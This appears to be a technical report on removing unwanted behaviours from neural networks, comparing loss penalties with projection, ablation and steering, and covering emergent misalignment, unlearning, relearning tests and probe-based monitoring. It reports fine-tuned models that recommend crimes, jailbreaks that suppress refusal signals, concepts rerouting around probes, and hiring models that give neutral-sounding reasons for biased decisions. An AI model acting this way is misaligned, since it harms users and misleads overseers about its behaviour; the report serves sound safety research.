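# Removing an unwanted behaviour from a neural network: penalties compared with projection and ablation

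## Background: directions, penalties and projections

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the loss, a measure of error. A network can reach a low loss in different ways. A classifier trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds can use the bird or, if the training photographs show waterbirds over water, the background. A language model trained on human preferences can score well by being right or by agreeing with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces such behaviours to underspecification: if two internal features lower the loss equally well, training does not favour either one.

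Better data can rule out some of these solutions, but developers can't always supply it. If every waterbird in the collection is shown over water, relabelling can't separate the bird from the background. Researchers have therefore tried to act on the network's internal computation. Some add a term to the loss that penalises the unwanted feature, while others delete the part of the internal activity that carries it.

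### Activations and the residual stream

A network computes in layers, each taking in a vector of numbers and outputting another. The vector at a given layer for a given input is the *activation*, written $h$. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has one activation per token at every layer. The activation has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

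Current language models are transformers, built from a stack of near-identical blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that one running vector per token passes through the whole network and accumulates contributions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the *residual stream*. In the schematic form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, which leaves out normalisation steps, each block changes a token's activation from $h$ to

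$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a + m,$$

where $a$ is the vector that the attention layer computes for that token and $m$ the vector that the MLP computes.

Everything enters the residual stream by addition, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Many blocks contribute to what the stream holds at layer 20, for example, and the blocks after it can add more of the same. Many image classifiers also have this additive structure.

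### Finding the direction of a concept

To act on a concept inside a network one first has to locate it. Most of the methods discussed here rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts a person would recognise, such as harmfulness or grammatical number, correspond roughly to straight-line directions among the activations. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write an activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of such directions,

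$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where each $v_j$ has length 1 and $\alpha_j$ is the amount of concept $j$ present. The inner product $(h-b)^\top v$ then estimates how much of the concept with direction $v$ the activation contains. The hypothesis is an approximation. Some concepts take up several dimensions or lie along a curve, and a direction fitted on one style of prompt can fail on another.

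The simplest way to estimate a *concept direction* is the *difference of means*. One collects activations from inputs with the concept and from inputs without it, averages each group, subtracts, and rescales the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}.$$

A *probe* is a small separate predictor trained to detect the concept from the activation. It is usually linear and estimates the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(w^\top h + c)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets $w$ and $c$. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the probe's flat decision boundary and serves as the concept's direction, as in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023).

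The difference of means and the probe often give different directions. Suppose activations have two entries, the concept $c$ is 0 or 1, and a noise term $n$ enters both entries equally, so that $h = (c+n,\ n)$. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$. A good probe points along $(1, -1)$ instead, because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly $c$. Borrowing terms from neuroimaging, Fel and colleagues call the difference of means a *pattern*, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the probe a *filter*, the direction that best detects the concept. In general the filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the pattern, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the two point the same way when the activations vary equally in all directions. Fel and colleagues argue for using the pattern when the goal is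 to change a network rather than monitor it.

Unlike both of these methods, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not need labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called an *SAE latent*, has a value, which is zero on most tokens, and a direction, which it contributes to the sum when the value is not zero. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts on which its value is highest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for OpenAI's model GPT-4o. An SAE's encoder contains filters, which compute the latents' values, and its decoder contains patterns, which are the latents' directions, so the decoder direction is the one to use for an intervention.

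### The penalty and the projection

A penalty changes what training minimises. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the network, $R(\theta)$ for the ordinary task loss and $\omega(\theta)$ for a measure of the unwanted thing that is never negative. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = R(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta),$$

where the weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the price. A simple choice for $\omega$ is the average of $(v^\top h)^2$, the squared component of the activation along the concept direction. An activation with component 2 then costs $4\lambda$, one with component 0.5 costs $0.25\lambda$, and one with no component along $v$ costs nothing. The penalty forbids none of these, which is why it counts as a *soft* constraint, and a finite $\lambda$ need not bring $\omega$ to zero. What $\omega$ should measure depends on what one means by removal, since a network can represent a concept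 without its output depending on it.

A projection acts on the activation itself, between one layer and the next. For a direction $v$ of length 1 it replaces $h$ by

$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - vv^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplied out, this is $h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$: measure how much of $h$ lies along $v$, and subtract exactly that much.

Let $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1, and let the activation be $h = (2,\ 1)$. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2v = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ leaves $h' = (0.8,\ -0.6)$, whose component along $v$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. A different activation, $(5,\ 5)$, has component 7 along $v$, and subtracting $7v = (4.2,\ 5.6)$ also leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. The two activations differed only along $v$, so the projection maps them to the same vector, and no later layer can recover the difference from that vector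 alone. This makes the constraint *hard*. The drawback is that the projection removes anything useful the network encoded along $v$ together with the concept.

The matrix $P = I - AA^\top$ removes several directions at once when the columns of $A$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. *Ablation* is a broader term that covers both deleting a direction and setting a single unit or SAE latent to zero. Karlekar and colleagues give a general formula that also allows partial edits, $h' = h + (\alpha' - \hat\alpha)\,v$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the measured amount of the concept and $\alpha'$ is the desired amount. With the offset $b$ at zero, $\alpha' = 0$ gives the projection, while $\alpha' = \hat\alpha/2$ leaves half the concept in and turns $(2,\ 1)$ into $(1.4,\ 0.2)$.

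### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Much of the research uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a version that trains far fewer numbers. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, called an adapter, which is added to give $W + BA$. Here $B$ is a tall thin matrix, $A$ is a short wide one (unrelated to the $A$ in the projection), and their shared inner dimension is the rank. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. A $5{,}120 \times 5{,}120$ weight matrix holds about 26 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction to it holds only 10,240.

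*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. By Nadaf's account, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Bad advice can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, it proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the more familiar problem of a fine-tuned model that merely stops refusing harmful requests.

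The phenomenon is a convenient test case because experimenters can produce it in some models with a few thousand examples and an adapter, then compare the result with the original model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, so studies of prevention start from a model and a dataset for which it reliably appears. The test is also demanding, because the training loss rewards bad advice in one domain and a successful method has to stop the bad behaviour from spreading while that reward stays in place.

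### Soft or hard, during training or after

Methods for removing a behaviour can impose a soft or a hard constraint, either during training or after it, and all four combinations exist.

A soft method during training is BLOCK-EM, from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tune a model on bad advice while a frozen copy of the original processes the same text. For a chosen set of SAE latents linked to misalignment, the loss gains a term proportional to

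$$\max\!\left(0,\; a_k - a_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2,$$

where $a_k$ is the value of latent $k$ in the model under training and $a_k^{\text{base}}$ its value in the frozen copy. The term is zero unless fine-tuning has pushed the latent above its original level. Latents that misalignment lowers get the mirror image.

Nadaf's experiment uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty. He extracts a small set of directions from the model before fine-tuning, then projects them out of the residual stream on every forward pass (every run from input to output) throughout fine-tuning. The later layers never receive the components along those directions, and the weights adjust to their absence.

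*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a hard method used after training. It computes a projection from the statistics of the model's activations and applies it without changing any weights. The projection is an oblique version of $P$ designed for *linear erasure*, which means that afterwards no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

After training, there is no loss to add a penalty to, so the soft option is steering. It is soft in the sense that it shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the activation contained. Wang and colleagues add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation at every token, using a negative multiple to suppress the behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* instead describes steering towards latents associated with helpful answers, at a fixed strength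 of 0.4 times the median activation length. If $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, a shift of $-2v$ reduces the component of $(2,\ 1)$ along $v$ to zero but leaves $(5,\ 5)$ with a component of 5.

The timing matters because the weights change only during training. At each step, gradient descent estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. In a frozen network, deleting $v$ at one layer changes the input to the later layers but not the functions they compute. The concept can survive only if the network already had a copy of it in another direction or could already compute it at another layer.

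While a network is training, using the concept still lowers the task loss wherever the concept was useful. With $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ as before, suppose the earlier layers write the concept along $v$. The projection $P$ deletes it there but leaves the perpendicular direction $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ unchanged. If a small change in the weights puts a trace of the concept along that direction and the loss falls, the next step will add a little more. A penalty on $(v^\top h)^2$ leaves the same gap, because it is zero for anything along $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. This report uses *rerouting* to mean that a constrained concept returns through another direction, layer or code. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention and avoid the word "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal, whereas training only follows the gradient of the loss. A frozen network stays frozen only until someone fine-tunes it, which anyone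 can do if its weights are public.

A developer may know roughly which direction or feature carries an unwanted behaviour while the training data still reinforce that behaviour. Should the developer penalise the feature or remove it, and will the behaviour stay away if training continues?

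## What counts as removing a behaviour

Researchers who report that they removed a behaviour from a network can mean any of five things. A network can pass the test for one of these claims and fail the test for another.

1. The output no longer shows the behaviour. A single prompt that brings the behaviour out refutes this, and it may only have to ask in a roundabout way. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) examines models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts, and finds that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recover more than direct questions do.
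2. The network no longer relies on the concept. To refute this, change the concept in the input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes.
3. A particular probe no longer reads the concept. If that probe beats guessing on new labelled examples, the claim is false.
4. No reader can recover the concept. One successful reader refutes this. Nobody can try every reader, so experiments can't confirm it, although a proof can sometimes cover a whole class of readers, as LEACE does for linear probes.
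5. The behaviour does not come back after further training or a small intervention. One can fine-tune the network, or add a deleted direction back into its activations. The claim is false if the behaviour returns sooner than a network that never had it would learn it. The next section describes an autoencoder whose silent output researchers could restore.

Fel and colleagues draw a broader distinction between *expression*, which is how strongly a concept appears in a network's outputs or activations, and *reliance*, which is how much the output depends on that concept. "Produce no harmful text" is a rule about expression, while "Don't let gender affect this score" is about reliance. A network can obey the second rule and still represent gender.

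### A résumé screener that represents gender

Suppose a screener's activation $h$ has two entries, $q$ for qualifications and $g$ for gender, where $g$ is 1 or −1. A probe can read gender from the second entry without error, whether the screener outputs the score $q$ or $q + 0.1g$. Swapping the applicant's gender leaves $q$ unchanged but moves $q + 0.1g$ by 0.2, so probe accuracy is the same for the fair screener and the biased one. A linear score $w^\top h + c$ is unaffected by the swap exactly when $w^\top v = 0$, where $v$ is the gender direction.

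*Amnesic Probing* (2020) similarly points out that a probe on a language model can beat chance under some conditions even when the property it reads is linguistically meaningless noise, which the model is unlikely to use. The paper instead deletes a property from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. A drop in performance is evidence that the model relied on the property, though the deletion may also have removed something else stored along the same directions.

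In hiring, the usual test of whether a model relies on race or gender is an audit with pairs of résumés that differ only in a name or pronoun. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran such audits on commercial and open language models that they had instructed not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple settings. With realistic details added, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for these decisions. A model that passes an audit in one context may therefore still be biased in another.

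Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of open models. They estimated race and gender directions from a separate synthetic dataset and, at each layer, moved every activation's component along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The remaining bias was usually under 1% and always under 2.5%. Like a projection, this gives every applicant the same component along each direction. Setting the component to zero instead badly damaged some models, and Gemma-3 stopped giving valid answers. This may be because zero was far from the values its later layers normally received.

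Audits can also make a model's reliance on race look smaller than it is. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports results for 14 models, each tested on more than 24,000 paired postings. Among OpenAI's models, the average gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, with no significant gap in 2026. But if swapping race helps some applicants and hurts others equally, the average gap is zero even though the model still relies on race.

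### A model that must recognise harm

Deleting gender from a résumé screener's activations at worst removes more than necessary. Deleting harmfulness from a language model's activations can defeat the purpose, because the model has to recognise that a request for help with a bomb is harmful in order to refuse it. The developer wants no harmful content in the output but needs the model to use the concept of harm.

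Harmfulness and refusal are also separate inside the network, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers found one direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. To test whether the two differ, they appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions and steered the model along each direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness result is the stronger evidence, because steering towards refusal could itself favour the word "No".

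Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. A detector built from the remaining harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model. Projecting out harmfulness would have removed the signal this detector uses.

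Toxicity is a similar case. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the small language model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse. The model with 10% of its data from 4chan was more toxic than one trained on clean text alone, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. After weak steering away from toxicity, it was less toxic, scoring 16.3 against 36.3, and steering worsened general language modelling by nearly the same amount in both models. When more than 10% of the data came from 4chan, toxicity after steering rose again.

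Li and colleagues explain this by how distinctly a network represents a concept. In a toy transformer with more features than dimensions, the direction of a rare feature overlapped heavily with those of other features, and the overlap shrank as the feature became more common in training. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on little toxic text has no distinct toxicity direction to steer along or project out.

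Ignorance can still be a good goal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data and got models that lacked the knowledge and were hard to teach it. They suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. Sycophancy and emergent misalignment are also propensities. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

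### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a probe can still read a concept after training depends on how much of the original probe one is then allowed to change. Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring on this basis.

| Level | Reader | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original probe | Nothing |
| L2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The direction |
| L3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
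| L4 | A probe at another layer | The layer as well |
| L5 | A separate model reading the input or output | Everything |

If L1 fails and L2 succeeds, the concept has moved to another direction. If every linear probe fails, the concept can still be encoded nonlinearly. Suppose the activation is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ when a concept is present and $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ when it is absent, all equally often. Both groups have mean zero, so a linear probe trained in the usual way ends up making the same guess for every input. But the product of the two entries is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a probe that can multiply them can detect the concept perfectly.

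Something close to this happened when Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at an intermediate layer of DINOv2, an image model, while training it to classify waterbirds and landbirds. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random water background above a random land one (0.5 is chance). At that layer, the original direction scored 0.44, a refitted linear probe 0.59, and a nonlinear probe above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again, because the layers in between had made the nonlinear code linear again. Someone who checked only L1 and L2 at the edited layer would have concluded that the background was gone.

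Failure at L3 is better evidence of absence, particularly when the probe is more powerful than the part of the network after it. If such a probe has enough data and still finds nothing, the rest of the network probably can't use the concept from that layer either. At L5, a separate model may detect harm in a text, but this doesn't show that the network that wrote the text still represents harm.

### Relearning tests

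The probes at L1 to L4 all read activations, but a network's weights can hold information that can't be detected from its activations on the inputs tested. This problem is familiar in *machine unlearning*, the attempt to delete facts or skills from a trained model. One standard method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model with a penalty on its activations. One term of the loss pushes activations at chosen layers towards a random direction on texts about the unwanted subject, while another keeps activations on other texts close to their original values. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes on RMU models do poorly, but jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

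A relearning test fine-tunes the model on some of what it should have forgotten and measures how fast its knowledge comes back. But fine-tuning also adds knowledge, so if the model gives a correct answer after being trained on it, the test can't show whether that knowledge was still in the model or was newly learned.

Deeb and Roger got around this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on one part, $T$, and tested it on the rest, $V$. Since $T$ carries almost no information about $V$, correct answers on $V$ beyond guessing must come from what was still in the weights. Their formal standard for removal is

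$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights, $U$ the unlearning method and $I$ the mutual information. In words, someone holding the unlearned weights could guess the answer no better than someone without them. High accuracy on $V$ refutes this. Low accuracy only suggests that it holds.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and split each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions, with four parts (628 questions) for retraining and the fifth, $V$, for testing. They compared RMU, gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on other text, and training on wrong answers. They included only settings where the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on $V$ after retraining was at least 88% of what the original model reached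 after the same retraining, for all three methods.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove, so a test on such facts can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. The same problem may affect *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), which proposes a newer method and presents a case study in which it passes the retraining test. The case study uses one person's year of birth, which looks like a fact added by fine-tuning.

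A relearning test could miss facts that a method had hidden one by one in different parts of the network. It also doesn't work for a skill such as coding, because training on some of the skill teaches the rest. Sycophancy has the same problem, so a relearning test for a behaviour needs a reference, ideally a model that never had the behaviour and goes through the same further training.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built such a reference. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, which is about as complete as removal can be when judged by outputs. When both were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A freshly initialised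 network that had been trained to imitate the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three models' outputs nearly matched before the Korean training, so the difference must lie in what the bilingual model's weights had kept.

Further training can undo forgetting even when it is unrelated to the forgotten subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to push activations on harmful text away from their original directions. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not affect their models trained on filtered data, which also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. However, these models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

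*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes forgotten content returning after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, based on a small network that computes logical formulas. When the researchers erased one clause and then fine-tuned the network on unrelated ones, the weights retraced the path of the erasure almost exactly. In language models, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of the activations, and that relearning reverses those changes much more easily than changes to minor components.

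Some recent methods do better, but a good score can be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a relearning attack. RMU's model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Several others regained little because unlearning had damaged them so badly overall that there was little left to recover. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares its models with one trained without the unwanted data, and its best variant stays close to that reference throughout a relearning attack that used 1% of the full dataset. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run more, so resistance to relearning is only known up to the amount of training that someone has tried.

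## What a penalty does to a network

### Shrinking without removing

Suppose a network does best at its task when an activation contains an unwanted concept in the amount $a = 1$, and its task loss is $(a-1)^2$. Adding a squared penalty gives

$$L(a) = (a-1)^2 + \lambda a^2.$$

At the minimum the derivative, $2(a-1) + 2\lambda a$, is zero, so

$$a = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty weight of 1 halves the concept and a weight of 16 leaves 1/17 of it, but no finite weight removes it completely. The penalty's slope, $2\lambda a$, approaches zero as $a$ does, while the task loss still has a slope of −2 at $a = 0$, so the task loss always has the steeper slope when $a$ is close enough to zero.

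With an absolute-value penalty, the loss is $(a-1)^2 + \lambda|a|$. This penalty can bring $a$ to exactly zero because its slope stays at $\lambda$ however small $a$ gets. The minimum is at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$ while $\lambda$ is below 2, and at zero from $\lambda = 2$ onwards. Mathematicians call such a penalty *exact* because a finite weight is enough to satisfy the constraint.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Concept left by the squared penalty | Concept left by the absolute-value penalty |
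|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0 |

The threshold of 2 comes from the slope of the task loss at zero. If the task loss were $10(a-1)^2$, the threshold would be 20. A developer therefore can't tell which penalty weight will remove a behaviour without knowing how strongly the training data reward it.

SAEs are often trained with the absolute-value penalty, because most of their latents should be exactly zero on any given token. But the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give the example of an SAE with one latent and $\lambda = 1$, which reconstructs 1/2 when the right answer is 1. To avoid this, they split the encoder into a part that determines whether a latent is active and a part that sets its size, and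 penalise only the first. The penalty in BLOCK-EM is squared, so if the fine-tuning data keep increasing a latent's activation, the latent should settle somewhat above its original level.

A squared penalty can reduce a network's use of a concept to exactly zero if the task doesn't need the concept. Suppose a second feature $b$ can do the same job, so that the loss is $(a+b-1)^2 + \lambda a^2$. The minimum is at $a = 0$, $b = 1$ for every positive $\lambda$. Fel and colleagues prove a general version for a linear readout on fixed activations, when the penalty measures how much the readout uses the concept. If at least one solution with the lowest task loss ignores the concept, then every solution that minimises the penalised loss ignores it too, for any positive penalty weight. The confounded waterbird photographs come close to this case, since the bird alone is enough to predict the label.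 Fine-tuning on bad advice is harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance whether the model can learn the advice equally well without the penalised feature.

### Escape by rescaling

This assumes that the rest of the network uses $a$ in a fixed way. Suppose instead that the next layer multiplies $a$ by a trainable gain $u$, so that the concept contributes $ua$ to the output. When $a = 1$ and $u = 1$, the contribution is 1. If $a$ falls to 0.1 and $u$ rises to 10, the contribution is still 1, but the squared penalty falls from $\lambda$ to $0.01\lambda$. Nothing limits how far $a$ can shrink as $u$ grows, so the penalty can approach zero while the output stays the same.

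SAE researchers have known about this for years. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that without a safeguard, training can lower the absolute-value penalty by making the latents arbitrarily small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction at 1 so that the gain can't grow. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, list two other safeguards: a penalty on the weights and a rule that allows only the $k$ largest latents to be nonzero. In a language model, the gain is in the layers after the penalised activation, and it can grow if those layers are also being trained.

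A penalty on the weights helps only if it is strong. Add $\mu u^2$ to the loss and write $p = ua$ for the concept's contribution to the output. The cheapest way to divide $p$ between activation and gain costs

$$\min_{ua = p}\left(\lambda a^2 + \mu u^2\right) = 2\sqrt{\lambda\mu}\,|p|.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.0001$ this is $0.02|p|$, and minimising $(p-1)^2 + 0.02|p|$ gives $p = 0.99$. The activation falls to about 0.1 and the gain rises to about 10, so the output keeps 99% of the concept. With the gain fixed at 1, the same $\lambda$ would have removed half of it. However, squared penalties on the activation and the gain together act as an absolute-value penalty on the product of the two, so they remove the concept completely if they are strong enough.

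A penalty can also be independent of scale. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) takes a latent's values across many inputs and divides the sum of their absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing every value by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. This penalty works for an SAE, where each latent should be active on only a few inputs, but it is a poor measure of removal because a concept that appears rarely and strongly receives almost no penalty.

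The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on how the SAE's latents are scaled. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a latent value of 1 need not represent the same change to the activation in two different dictionaries. A penalty weight tuned with one SAE may therefore be too weak or too strong with another.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer usually knows how much of a behaviour is acceptable, but not which $\lambda$ will achieve it. Constrained optimisation starts from the acceptable level. It minimises the task loss $R(\theta)$ subject to $\omega(\theta) \leq \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The simplest method still trains on a penalised loss, but it adjusts the weight, now called a *multiplier*, after each step:

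$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\omega(\theta) - \varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the network exceeds the limit and falls when the network is below it.

With the same loss $(a-1)^2$ and the limit $a^2 \leq 0.01$, the multiplier rises until $a$ reaches 0.1, at $\lambda = 9$. If this loss were ten times as large, the multiplier would rise to 90 and $a$ would still end at 0.1. If the limit on $a^2$ is zero, the multiplier keeps growing, because no finite weight on a squared penalty brings $a$ to zero. With a limit of zero on $|a|$, the multiplier can stop at 2.

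Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. For some problems, no fixed weight gives the right answer. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x \leq \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the solution is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. The penalised version, $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$, curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. Any $\lambda$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. Any $\lambda$ above 1 gives $x = 0$, which meets the limit but leaves $\cos x$ at 1. Neural network losses also curve downwards in some places and upwards in others, though it is hard to tell whether a particular training problem has this defect.

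The other arguments are more practical. In one example, a search for a penalty weight that would leave half of a network's parameters at zero took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can need only one. Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the constrained method's adjustable multiplier, 15 did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised classifier closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the experiment shows only that the multiplier is easier to tune. The multiplier made training about 5% slower in this task and under 2%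 slower in the other.

They also make an argument about accountability. If a language model must give no unsafe answers, lowering $\lambda$ relaxes that requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising $\varepsilon$ visibly changes the rule.

Adjustable multipliers also have problems. Training estimates the violation from small batches, so the multiplier is noisy and may oscillate. The plain update doesn't converge in the cosine example, and Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping. As with penalties, a network can also meet the limit on its training data and exceed it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty for a mild preference or a quantity with no meaningful threshold.

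A limit also doesn't help if it applies to the wrong quantity. An activation of 0.1 satisfies $a^2 \leq 0.01$, but with a gain of 10 the concept still has its full effect on the output.

### Penalising the activation, the gradient or their product

The gain $u$ is the slope of the output as the activation moves along the concept direction, so it directly measures how much the output relies on the concept. Fel and colleagues penalise either this slope, which they call the gradient, or the slope multiplied by the activation's component along the direction, which they call gradient times input. Penalising the activation is a third option.

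| Penalised quantity | Squared term | What lowers it | Effect of a tenth of the activation at ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $a^2$ | Encoding less of the concept | Falls a hundredfold |
| Gradient | $u^2$ | Reading less of the concept | Rises a hundredfold |
| Gradient times input | $(ua)^2$ | Either one | None |

The biased résumé screener outputs $q + 0.1g$, so its slope along the gender direction is 0.1. A gradient penalty pushes that slope towards zero but does not penalise the gender entry itself. A penalty on the activation does penalise the gender entry, whether or not the score uses it.

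The gradient penalty has almost no effect on the encoder, the layers below the penalised activation. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces. For example, $\max(0,\ 3a-1)$ has slope 3 at both $a = 2$ and $a = 1.9$. A small change in the activation doesn't change the slope, so the encoder gets no gradient from the penalty. The biases (the constants that each unit adds) get none either, because shifting a straight line doesn't change its slope. Only the weights in the layers above the activation get a gradient. Computing it requires a derivative of a derivative, which ordinary software handles with a second backward pass.

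The gradient penalty also has a rescaling problem, in the opposite direction. Making the activation ten times larger and the gain ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged and cuts the penalty to a hundredth. The penalty itself doesn't push the encoder toward larger activations, but the task loss can if the encoder is being trained.

Gradient times input is unchanged by rescaling in either direction, but it reaches zero whether the readout stops using the concept or the encoder stops producing it, and the loss does not distinguish between the two. Fel and colleagues tested which happens in the image model DINOv2 by scaling the part of the penalty's gradient that passes through the activation. When they scaled that part to zero or near zero, a probe fitted before training detected the background as well as it did in an unpenalised model. Above a critical scale, the probe abruptly stopped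 working, and that scale was lower for larger $\lambda$.

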